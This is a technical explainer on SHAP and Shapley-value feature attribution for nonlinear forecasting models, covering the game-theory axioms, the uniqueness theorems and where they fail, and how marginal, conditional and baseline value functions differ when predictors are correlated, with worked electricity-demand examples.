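# SHAP feature attribution for nonlinear forecasting models: what Shapley values guarantee and where they mislead

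## Forecasts, predictors and the Shapley value

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a machine learning model's prediction by splitting it into one number per input. For a forecast of high electricity demand, it might attribute some of the megawatts to the heat and some to the day being a Monday. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the method in 2017. It splits the prediction using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to share the proceeds of a joint venture.

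A SHAP value describes what a model computes. Forecasters usually also want to know which inputs make the forecasts accurate and what drives demand, prices or sales in the world. People often read SHAP values as answers to all three questions, which causes much of the confusion about the method.

### What a forecasting model takes in and gives out

A forecasting model is a function from known quantities, called predictors or features, to future ones. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) used a typical set of predictors in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* to forecast the hourly electricity load of TransnetBW, which runs the transmission grid in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Their models receive past values of the load, called lags. Lag 1 is the latest hourly value at the time of forecasting, and lag 24 is the value 23 hours before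 that. One of the models accepts 8,192 lags, about 48 weeks. The models also receive outside predictors (temperature and solar irradiance) and a calendar variable that equals 1 on Sundays and public holidays and 0 on other days. They output a load forecast for each of the next 24 hours.

Lagged load values are available only up to the present. Tomorrow's temperature is also unknown, so a grid operator has to use a weather forecast. (Hertel and colleagues used reconstructed historical weather instead, so their accuracy figures are an upper bound.) The calendar is known in advance, and it carries information that the history of the series lacks. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues, 2026) tested four current general-purpose forecasting models on nine datasets, with and without the calendar. For TimesFM-3,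 the best encoding for holidays cut the holiday error from 2.12 to 1.00, on a scale where 1 is the typical error of repeating last week's values. On other days the error barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.61.

The same calendar information can be encoded in different ways. Kreusel and colleagues supplied hour, weekday and holiday status as three plain numbers in one run and as 32 columns, mostly zeros, in another. Anyone explaining a model that uses the second encoding has to decide whether to treat weekday as one input or seven.

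The output needs a similar decision, because a forecast is rarely one number. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software package for Shapley explanations, treats a simple forecast from past values as a regression with the lags as inputs and $h$ outputs, one for each step ahead, or horizon. One of its examples forecasts temperature for each of the next three days from the two latest days, so a full explanation has six numbers, two for each horizon.

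### Why coefficients run out

A linear model comes with its own explanation. In

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$$

the coefficient $\beta_i$ is the amount by which the forecast moves when predictor $i$ rises by one unit, whatever values the other predictors take. For one particular forecast, the product $\beta_ix_i$ looks like the natural measure of what predictor $i$ contributed. Even here there is a catch, which Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out: the product tacitly compares $x_i$ with zero. Suppose forecast demand rises by 3 megawatts per degree Celsius. At 20 °C the product is 60 megawatts. Rewrite the model in Fahrenheit and it becomes 113 megawatts, although every forecast is the same as before. Measuring from the average, as in $\beta_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$, cures this particular problem, but the explanation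 is then relative to an average, and somebody has to choose which average.

Tree ensembles and neural networks have no counterpart to $\beta_i$. A tree ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions (is it warmer than 24 °C? is it a weekday?) that ends in a number. Temperature may appear in many of these questions, and the effect of each one on the forecast depends on the answers before it. In a neural network, the first layer typically mixes temperature with the other predictors, and later layers transform the result nonlinearly and mix it again. Reading every parameter of either model therefore doesn't reveal how temperature affected the forecast.

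A single slope would also be the wrong thing to look for. Hertel and colleagues studied two large pretrained neural networks, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, and found that a day-to-day rise in temperature lowered the load forecast below about 15 °C, plausibly because part of the region heats with electricity. On warmer days the same rise had much less effect.

### One forecast or a whole year of them

A local explanation covers a single forecast, such as why the model predicted so little demand for the first of May. A global explanation ranks the predictors by their importance across many forecasts. A common way to get this ranking is to average the absolute values of each predictor's local attributions over all the forecasts.

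Hertel and colleagues did this for a year of forecasts. Past load received 89 percent of the total for Chronos-2 and 87 percent for TabPFN-TS, while the holiday variable received 4.5 and 6.5 percent. The local explanations are evidence for keeping the holiday variable despite its small share. On 1 May 2025, a public holiday that fell on a Thursday, it pulled Chronos-2's forecast down. On 2 May it pushed the forecast back up, against the downward pull of the previous day's low load. A predictor of this kind has most of its effect on a few days, so its average over a year is small.

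The ranking reflects how far each predictor moves the forecasts, not how much it improves them. Temperature, irradiance and the holiday variable together received about 11 percent of Chronos-2's attributions, yet adding them to the model cut its mean absolute error by 27 percent, from 214 to 156 megawatts.

### Sharing a total among players

The local attributions use an idea from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve together and how their members might divide it. A game has a finite set of players $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$ and a value function $v$, which gives a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players, called a coalition. The empty coalition gets $v(\varnothing)=0$. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit on a given day is $v(S)$ when the employees in $S$ turn up for work. The problem is how to divide $v(N)$, the profit when everybody comes,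 among the employees.

*The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, shows why a company cannot always pay each employee what it would lose without them. Suppose the work needs everybody, so that $v(N)=1$ and every smaller coalition is worth 0. Losing any one employee would cost the company its whole profit of 1, and it cannot pay that amount to each of them.

Suppose instead that the players arrive one at a time and each receives the amount their arrival adds to the total. These amounts always add up to $v(N)$, because each is measured from the total reached just before that player arrived. But a player's amount depends on the order of arrival, so Shapley averages it over all possible orders.

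A game with two players shows the whole calculation. Let the players be two predictors, temperature and weekday, and let the model's demand forecast lie 30 megawatts above its average forecast. Suppose that with only the temperature known the forecast would lie 15 megawatts above average, with only the weekday known 10, and with neither known 0. Two players can join in two orders:

| Joining order | Temperature adds | Weekday adds | Total |
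|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, then weekday | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Weekday, then temperature | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 | 30 |

Temperature's Shapley value is 17.5 megawatts and weekday's is 12.5. Alone, temperature contributes 15 and weekday 10. The remaining 5 megawatts appear only when both predictors are present, and the averaging splits them equally.

### The formula, twice

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put the general definition as a small probability model. Arrange the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely. A player's value is the expected amount that the player adds to those who came before. Write $P_i^{\pi}$ for the set of players ahead of player $i$ in the order $\pi$. Then

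$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big].$$

When the players are predictors, this also gives a way to compute SHAP values, which *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) presents as the naive algorithm. The algorithm goes through every order of the predictors, adds them one by one, records how the prediction changes at each step, and averages each predictor's changes over all the orders.

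The recipe repeats itself a great deal. If temperature arrives third, after weekday and humidity, it makes no difference which of those two came first, or how the predictors behind temperature line up. So one can collect all the orders that have the same coalition $S$ ahead of player $i$. The members of $S$ can line up in $|S|!$ ways, and the $n-|S|-1$ players behind $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. The product of the two counts is the number of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, use this count to rewrite the average as a weighted sum over coalitions, the form in which most papers on SHAP print it:

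$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big].$$

The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which a player joins a given coalition. With three players, a player joins nobody in 1/3 of the orders, each of the other two alone in 1/6, and both together in 1/3. Coalitions of each size have a total weight of $1/n$, because a player is equally likely to arrive at any position. Working with coalitions instead of orders also takes much less computation. Hertel and colleagues had seven players (four stretches of past load and three other predictors), which can line up in 5,040 orders but form only 128 coalitions, so they could run the model on every coalition.

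The survey article *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) gives an example from politics. A parliament has 100 seats and needs 51 votes to pass a law. One party holds 35 seats and five others hold 13 each. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the law and 0 if it cannot. If the parties join one at a time, the large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it joins third or fourth. This happens in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Counting by coalitions gives the same result. The large party is decisive when it joins two or three small parties, and there are ten ways to choose two and ten ways to choose three. Each of these twenty coalitions has weight $2!\,3!/6!=1/60$, for a total of 1/3. By symmetry, the five small parties split the remaining 2/3 equally, so each gets 2/15.

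### Four axioms and one solution

Averaging over orders sounds fair, but so do other rules. The case for this one rests on a theorem. Let $\phi$ be any rule that gives every player in every game a share, and ask it to satisfy four conditions:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the value of the full coalition. | $\sum_i\phi_i(v)=v(N)$ |
| Symmetry | Two players who add the same to every coalition get the same share. | If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$ |
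| Null player | A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. | If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$ |
| Linearity | The shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. | $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$ |

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Shapley proved this in 1953 in *A value for n-person games* (online edition 2009), using three axioms. He needed only three because, as Sobolev presents them in the encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, Shapley's version of efficiency already includes the null player condition. Game theorists usually call the linearity axiom additivity, and efficiency is called local accuracy in the SHAP literature.

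The axioms allow only one way to divide a game's worth among its players. Take a simple game in which a coalition is worth $c$ if it contains every member of some group $T$, and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ add nothing, so they get nothing. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes each share $c/|T|$. Every game is a sum of such simple games in exactly one way, so by linearity a player's share in the full game is the sum of its shares in the simple ones. The temperature and weekday game is the sum of three: one worth 15 that requires only temperature, one worth 10 that requires only weekday, and one worth 5 that requires both. Temperature gets $15+2.5$ and weekday gets $10+2.5$, the same numbers as before, now derived from the axioms alone.

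Dropping an axiom makes other rules possible. Always splitting the total equally, here 30 megawatts, satisfies every axiom except the null player condition. Always adding the weekday first, which gives 20 megawatts to temperature and 10 to weekday, violates only symmetry.

Shapley's original proof covered superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging. Forecasts can break this condition. Temperature alone might raise a forecast by 15 and humidity alone by 12, while the two together raise it by only 16 because they carry much of the same information. Dubey (1975), in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value*, removed the restriction and proved the theorem for all games. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the shares in a given game are fixed by imposing the axioms only on the games that can be built from its subgames by addition and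 subtraction. Someone explaining a single forecast therefore doesn't have to accept the axioms for every possible game.

Linearity is the axiom most open to doubt. Serrano considers it the one with the least normative content, more a mathematical convenience than a principle of fairness. It is convenient for tree ensembles because, if the coalition values add up over the trees, one can compute the shares for each tree and sum them. But the Shapley value can also be derived without linearity. As Serrano recounts, H. P. Young showed in 1985 that efficiency, symmetry and a condition called marginality together determine the same rule. Marginality requires that a player who makes the same contributions to coalitions in two games get the same share in both. The consistency property in the SHAP literature is closely related to marginality.

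None of these theorems specifies where $v$ comes from. Shapley's 1953 paper assumes that the value function represents the game adequately. For a company, one could in principle check this by observing what happens when half the staff stays at home. Chen and colleagues stress that a forecasting model is not a game by default. A model trained on temperature and weekday normally will not run on temperature alone, so someone has to decide what it would have predicted without the weekday, and this decision is harder when the predictors are correlated. The 15 and the 10 in the example depend on this decision. A different decision could produce different shares for the same model and forecast, and the uniqueness result would apply to those shares too.

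## How SHAP turns a forecast into a game, and what the theorem guarantees

The game between temperature and weekday started from ready-made numbers: 15 megawatts for temperature alone, 10 for weekday alone and 30 for both. SHAP derives such numbers from a model. Suppose a model forecasts demand, in megawatts, as

$$f(T,W)=50+10W+20T+20TW,$$

where $T$ is 1 on a hot day and 0 on a cool one, and $W$ is 1 on a weekday and 0 at the weekend. The last term makes heat matter more on weekdays, when it adds 40 megawatts instead of 20. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each predictor equal 1 half the time, independently of the other.

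The model forecasts 50 megawatts for a cool weekend day, 60 for a cool weekday, 70 for a hot weekend day and 100 for a hot weekday. The average of these four possible forecasts, 70, is the base value. The hot weekday forecast is 30 megawatts above the base value, and to explain it, SHAP has to divide that difference between temperature and day type.

Suppose we know that the day is hot but not whether it is a weekday. SHAP averages the model's forecasts over both values of $W$, which gives $(70+100)/2=85$, or 15 above the base value. Knowing only that it is a weekday gives $(60+100)/2=80$, or 10 above. These are the coalition values from before, so temperature gets 17.5 megawatts and weekday 12.5.

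Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP values in this way for any model. Write $x$ for the input to explain, $X$ for a random observation, and $x_S$ for the values of the predictors in $S$. The value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big],$$

the expected forecast given the predictors in $S$, minus the base value. The SHAP values are the Shapley values of this game. In the example it makes no difference whether one averages over all days or only over hot ones, because $T$ and $W$ are independent. With correlated predictors the two averages differ, and the next section takes up the choice between them.

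SHAP defines a separate game for each input. On a hot weekend day, the forecast equals the base value of 70, but temperature gets an attribution of +12.5 and weekday gets −12.5.

### An explanation in the form of a sum

Lundberg and Lee treat the explanation as a second, much simpler model. It has one switch $z_i$ per predictor, which is 1 if the predictor is present and 0 if it is absent:

$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z_i .$$

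For the hot weekday, $g=70+17.5z_T+12.5z_W$. This equals the forecast of 100 when both switches are on, but it gives 87.5 when only temperature is on, while the expected forecast is 85. Because $g$ adds separate effects and has no interaction term, it cannot match all four coalitions.

Six existing methods produce explanations of this form, including LIME and three methods already based on Shapley values. They differ in how they choose the numbers $\phi_i$. Lundberg and Lee propose three properties to settle the choice.

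Local accuracy, which restates the efficiency axiom for a model, requires the base value and the attributions to add up to the forecast, $f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$.

Under the missingness property, a predictor that is missing from the input, such as a temperature reading lost to a broken sensor, must get an attribution of 0. The property has no effect when every predictor has a value, as in the demand example. It differs from the null player axiom, which covers a player who is present but adds nothing.

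Consistency compares two models, $f$ and $f'$, at the same input. Write $f_x(S)$ for the expected forecast of $f$ when only the predictors in $S$ are known. If

$$f'_x(S\cup\{i\})-f'_x(S)\;\ge\; f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\quad\text{for every } S,$$

then $\phi_i(f',x)\ge\phi_i(f,x)$. In words, if a predictor adds at least as much in the new model as in the old one, whatever else is known, its attribution must not fall.

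Theorem 1 of the paper states that only one explanation of this form has all three properties, and that its attributions are the Shapley values.

### The property that Theorem 1 leaves out

Theorem 1 adapts a version of Young's 1985 result that uses strong monotonicity (consistency stated for games) instead of marginality. Lundberg and Lee keep efficiency but drop symmetry, arguing that consistency already implies it.

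Consistency does not imply symmetry, even when the shares sum to the right total. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, and van Batenburg (2025) worked the problem out in full in a bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. Both use a rule like the one that always adds the weekday first. Its shares sum to the right total. It is also consistent, because each predictor's share is the amount it adds to one particular coalition, and this amount cannot fall if the predictor adds at least as much to every coalition as before. But the rule is not symmetric. In van Batenburg's example, two interchangeable predictors are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. The rule gives one of them 2 and the other 1, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5.

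The corrected theorem adds symmetry and applies both symmetry and consistency only to predictors present in the input. Without this restriction, the properties can contradict each other. Missingness gives a missing predictor 0, and symmetry then gives 0 to any present predictor that adds the same amounts, so the attributions may not add up to the forecast. Van Batenburg also corrects the formula printed in Theorem 1, which applies the weights for coalitions without predictor $i$ to coalitions that contain it.

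None of this changes SHAP values, which satisfy symmetry anyway, but it weakens the claim that three properties alone rule out every alternative. That claim still appears in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods in which Sarpong and Commey (2026) state the theorem without symmetry.

### Why the properties leave only one division

The proof relies on a consequence of consistency. If a predictor adds the same amounts in two games, consistency applies in both directions, so its share in the first game can be neither lower nor higher than in the second. Its share therefore depends only on what it adds, which is the marginality condition from the previous section.

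In the demand game, temperature adds 15 megawatts alone and 20 when weekday is already included. In a second, invented game, both predictors add these amounts, so each is worth 15 alone and the two together are worth 35. The predictors are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry and efficiency give each 17.5. Temperature adds the same amounts in both games, so it must get 17.5 in the original game too. Weekday adds 10 alone and 15 when temperature is already included. In the matching invented game, each predictor is worth 10 alone and the two together are worth 25, so weekday's share is 12.5.

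With more players the argument takes more steps. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, builds a chain of games in which each game makes one more player interchangeable with the others. In his three-player example every player alone is worth 0, and the larger coalitions have these values:

| Game | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All three | Shares that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
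| Fully symmetric | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Everyone gets 1. |
| Intermediate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Player 3 adds the same as in the symmetric game and gets 1. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable and get 1.5 each. |
| Original | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Player 2 adds the same as in the intermediate game and gets 1.5. |

Similar chains fix the shares of players 1 and 3. Pintér shows that one can build such a chain for any number of players, so any rule with these properties must agree with the Shapley value in every game.

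The proof uses invented games, so the rule has to behave consistently in games that no fitted forecasting model would produce. To produce each game, Van Batenburg constructs an artificial model that outputs the required number for each coalition and 0 everywhere else.

### What consistency rules out

A standard importance measure for tree models violates consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) demonstrate this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with two small trees that predict a patient's risk from fever and cough. Tree A outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everybody else. Tree B adds 10 to this whenever the patient has a cough, so it outputs 90 for both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common.

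Tree B relies more on cough. In tree A, knowing about the cough adds 20 when nothing else is known and 40 when the fever is known. In tree B, the corresponding figures are 25 and 45. Knowing about the fever adds 20 when nothing else is known and 40 when the cough is known, in both trees.

Gain, the usual importance measure, credits each predictor with the fall in error when the tree splits on it. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), an earlier version of the work, compares two trees using mean squared error. Tree A splits first on fever, which lowers the error from 1,200 to 800, and then on cough, which lowers it to 0, so cough's gain is 800. Tree B splits first on cough, because cough is the more useful predictor in that tree. This lowers the error from 1,425 to 800, and the split on fever removes the rest. Cough's gain is therefore only 625 in tree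 B, although tree B relies on cough more than tree A does.

A method by Ando Saabas has the same flaw for single predictions. It follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each split with the change in the average output at that split.

| Measure | Tree A: fever | Tree A: cough | Tree B: fever | Tree B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value over all patients | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
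| Saabas value, patient with both symptoms | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP value, patient with both symptoms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Gain and the Saabas method go wrong because they add the predictors in a single order, the order of the splits. Gain's use of error instead of output is not the cause, since averaging the gains over both possible orders gives fever and cough 600 each in tree A, and 600 and 825 in tree B. The bias also appears in larger trees. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), when a tree requires several conditions at once, the Saabas method gives splits near the top much less credit than splits near the bottom.

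Lundberg and colleagues also showed tree A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points between fever and cough. The most common answer was 30 each. This supports symmetry, but it doesn't test how people would divide credit between unequal predictors, because the two symptoms play identical roles in tree A.

Consistency compares one predictor across two models, but people usually read a SHAP chart to compare two predictors within one model. The Shapley formula guarantees that temperature's SHAP value is at least as high as humidity's if temperature adds at least as much as humidity to every coalition that contains neither. If temperature adds more to some coalitions and humidity adds more to others, their ranking depends on how the formula weights the coalitions.

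### The linear model as a check

For a linear model with independent predictors, the game is simple enough to solve by hand. As Kumar and colleagues write it out, the expected forecast given the predictors in $S$ is

$$f_x(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{j\in S}\beta_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_j].$$

When predictor $i$ joins, $\beta_i\mathbb{E}[X_i]$ drops out of the second sum and $\beta_ix_i$ enters the first. The change is the same for every coalition, so averaging has no effect and

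$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,\big(x_i-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\big).$$

In a linear model, the SHAP value is the coefficient times the predictor's distance from its mean, so it is the same whether temperature is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If demand rises by 3 megawatts per degree Celsius and the average temperature is 12 °C, a day at 20 °C gets an attribution of 24 megawatts. A day at 5 °C gets −21 megawatts, even though the coefficient is positive, because it is colder than average.

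Lundberg and Lee state the same formula but print the model's intercept as the base value. The base value and attributions then sum to the forecast only if the predictors' means, multiplied by their coefficients, sum to zero. The demand model without its interaction, $50+10W+20T$, forecasts 80 on a hot weekday, and the formula attributes 5 to weekday and 10 to temperature. Adding these to the intercept of 50 gives only 65. The correct base value is the average forecast, which is also 65, and adding the attributions to it gives 80.

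The halved numbers puzzled a peer reviewer of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), who asked in the published NIPS reviews why SHAP does not simply return a model that is already interpretable, with predictors that are 0 or 1. The numbers are halved because SHAP compares the hot weekday with an average over all days, half of which are hot. Comparing that day with a cool weekend day instead gives the coefficients themselves, 10 and 20.

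### Two meanings of additivity, and a dispute about one of them

"Additive" in SHapley Additive exPlanations refers to local accuracy, which means that the base value and the attributions for one forecast sum to that forecast. Game theorists use "additivity" to mean the linearity axiom, which concerns sums of games.

A rule can satisfy linearity without making the shares sum to the total, or the reverse. Giving each predictor the value it has alone, here 15 and 10, satisfies linearity, but the shares sum to 25 instead of 30. Splitting the total equally among all predictors that add something to at least one coalition always gives the right sum but violates linearity. Neither property implies that the model is a sum of separate effects, since the demand model is not one and its SHAP values satisfy both.

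Lundberg and colleagues use linearity to compute SHAP values for an ensemble tree by tree. This works as long as all the games have the same players and background data.

It is less clear whether linearity is a reasonable requirement. Like Serrano, Kumar and colleagues question it, and they criticize SHAP for relying on it. They argue that the sum of two games has no particular meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". In their view, an axiom adopted mainly to make the answer unique does little to justify using that answer as an explanation.

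Kumar and colleagues then drop the linearity axiom. The equal-split rule satisfies all the other axioms, but for a linear model it gives the same share to every predictor that is not at its mean. In the demand model without the interaction, weekday and temperature would get 7.5 megawatts each, although temperature moves the forecast twice as far. Kumar and colleagues concede that linearity "seems necessary" for a game-based attribution to give meaningful numbers for such models. They still object to using Shapley values for models that multiply predictors together, where they find them as uninformative as equal splitting is for linear models. A later section examines those models.

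By Young's theorem, someone who rejects linearity but accepts efficiency, symmetry and consistency still ends up with the Shapley value. The equal-split rule also violates consistency. If temperature's coefficient drops from 20 to 10, weekday's equal share falls from 7.5 to 5, although weekday adds the same amount as before. The remaining dispute is over whether a predictor's share should depend only on its own added values. Young called this requirement "a type of independence condition rather than a monotonicity condition", as quoted in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023). It is easier to defend for forecasts than a rule about adding games, but it is still a choice.

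### Where the guarantees stop

Like Shapley's own theorem, Theorem 1 applies only after someone has chosen the value function. If the hot weekday is compared with a cool weekday instead of the average day, there are 40 megawatts to divide, and temperature gets all of them while weekday gets none. This division has every property in the theorem, just as 17.5 and 12.5 do. Sundararajan and Najmi list a series of published methods that all use the Shapley value but build the game differently. The theorem cannot justify choosing one of these methods over another, but it still determines the division within each game, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

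The game can even depend on how a programmer wrote the model. Filom's *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* presents two decision trees that compute the same function. A popular version of TreeSHAP, the fast SHAP algorithm for trees, ranks the predictors differently in each because it builds the game from the tree's structure.

Another limit is that the axioms describe the game, while users want to know about the model. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) separates the procedure into two steps, first constructing a value function from the model and then computing attributions from the value function. Shapley's axioms cover only the second step. A property holds for the whole procedure only if the value function preserves it in the first step.

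Despite the symmetry property, two predictors that the model treats alike can get different SHAP values, even when they are independent. Suppose heat and weekdays each add 10 megawatts and do not interact. If one day in ten is hot and seven in ten are weekdays, the linear formula gives heat 9 megawatts on a hot weekday and the weekday only 3, because it measures each predictor from its own average and hot days are rarer.

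Consistency is also easy to misread when a forecaster retrains a model on newer data. If the temperature coefficient rises from 3 to 3.5 megawatts per degree while the average temperature in the background data rises from 12 °C to 14 °C, temperature's attribution at 20 °C falls from 24 to 21 megawatts. The model responds more strongly to temperature than before, but temperature adds less in the new game, so consistency doesn't apply.

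When predictors are correlated, a predictor that the model ignores can receive credit. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, a model computes $y^2$ and never uses $x$. In almost all the data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, but the input to explain is a rare case in which both equal 5. In this data, $x=5$ implies $y=5$. In the game with conditional expectations, $x$ alone is therefore worth as much as $y$ alone, and each gets half of the 22.5 by which the prediction exceeds its average. The null player axiom still holds, because $x$ is not a null player in this game.

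Sundararajan and Najmi present a failure of linearity on the same data, using a model that returns $y^2$, a second that returns $x$, and their sum. The failure arises simply because they leave the unused predictor out of each separate game. If both predictors take part in all three games, $y$ gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to its 13.25 in the combined model. Anyone who explains an ensemble tree by tree with conditional expectations therefore has to keep every predictor in every game, even those a given tree does not use.

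Finally, an exact sum is weak evidence that the division is informative. Splitting 30 megawatts into 15 and 15, or 40 and −10, also gives the right total. Checking that SHAP values add up to the forecast can catch calculation errors, but it cannot show that the values answer the user's question.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about questions such as whether the prediction would rise if a predictor rose slightly. The result applies to SHAP and all other methods that meet two conditions. The attributions must sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, and when the model has no interactions, the method must treat each predictor's part separately. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no rule that uses these attributions to answer such questions can guarantee better answers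 than random guessing.

A model with only one predictor, such as temperature, shows why. Local accuracy requires the attribution to equal the forecast minus the average forecast. If the forecast is 100 and the average is 70, the attribution is 30, whether the forecast is rising or falling with temperature at that point. A flexible model can have almost any slope near the input and still have the same average, because its behaviour elsewhere can compensate.

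This is a worst-case result over all models in the class, so SHAP may do better on a particular one. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They cite a clinical trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect. That interpretation can be wrong even for a linear model, where a predictor at its mean gets a value of zero however large its coefficient.

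For questions of this kind, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. For example, setting $T$ to 0 shows how much lower the forecast would be if the hot weekday were cool. The forecast falls by 40 megawatts, from 100 to 60, whereas temperature's SHAP value is 17.5.

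## What leaving out a predictor means when predictors are correlated

In the hot weekday example, temperature and day type were independent, so averaging over all days gave the same result as averaging over hot days only. Weather predictors are rarely independent. Keep the same formula, but let the second predictor be humidity:

$$f(T,H)=50+10H+20T+20TH,$$

where $H$ is 1 on a humid day and 0 on a dry one. Suppose 40 percent of days are hot and humid, 40 percent cool and dry, 10 percent hot and dry, and 10 percent cool and humid. The model forecasts 100 megawatts for a hot humid day, 70 for a hot dry one, 60 for a cool humid one and 50 for a cool dry one. The average forecast is 73.

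Suppose we know that a day is hot but not whether it is humid. Half of all days are humid, so averaging over the humidity of all days gives $(70+100)/2=85$. But 80 percent of hot days are humid, so averaging over only the hot days gives $0.2\cdot70+0.8\cdot100=94$. Either number could serve as the model's forecast without humidity, and they lead to different SHAP values.

### Three value functions

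Write $x_S$ for the values of the present predictors and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the absent ones. Marginal SHAP draws the absent values from the background data without regard to the present ones:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big].$$

Conditional SHAP draws them from cases that match the present values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big].$$

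Baseline SHAP takes them from one fixed reference input $x'$, such as a cool dry day:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})-f(x').$$

For the hot humid day, the three games look like this, in megawatts:

| Value function | Temperature alone | Humidity alone | Both | SHAP value of temperature | SHAP value of humidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 12 | 7 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional | 21 | 19 | 27 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
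| Baseline (cool dry day) | 20 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Marginal and conditional SHAP both divide the 27-megawatt difference between this forecast and the average forecast among the predictors. Baseline SHAP instead divides the 50-megawatt difference between this forecast and the forecast for a cool, dry day.

Marginal SHAP is also an average of baseline SHAP values, as Chen and colleagues explain, with each background observation serving as the baseline in turn. With a cool dry day as the baseline, temperature gets 30 megawatts and humidity gets 20. With a cool humid day, temperature gets 40 and humidity gets zero. With a hot dry day, humidity gets 30 and temperature gets zero. With another hot humid day, both get zero. Weighting these results by how common each kind of day is gives temperature $0.4\cdot30+0.1\cdot40=16$ and humidity $0.4\cdot20+0.1\cdot30=11$.

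Marginal SHAP takes all absent values from the same observation, so it preserves the correlations among the absent predictors and breaks only their correlations with the present ones. Some methods draw every predictor separately, which can change the base value. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with a model that multiplies two predictors, both 0 in half the data and both 1 in the other half. The average output is 0.5 over the actual data but 0.25 over separate draws of the two predictors.

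If the predictors are independent, the values of the present predictors give no information about the absent ones, so the conditional distribution of $X_{\bar S}$ is the same as its marginal distribution. The marginal and conditional formulas therefore agree for every coalition and give the same SHAP values.

A linear model shows how correlation drives them apart. Take $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, where both predictors have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Marginal SHAP gives the first predictor $\beta_1x_1$. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives its conditional SHAP value:

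$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\big(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\big).$$

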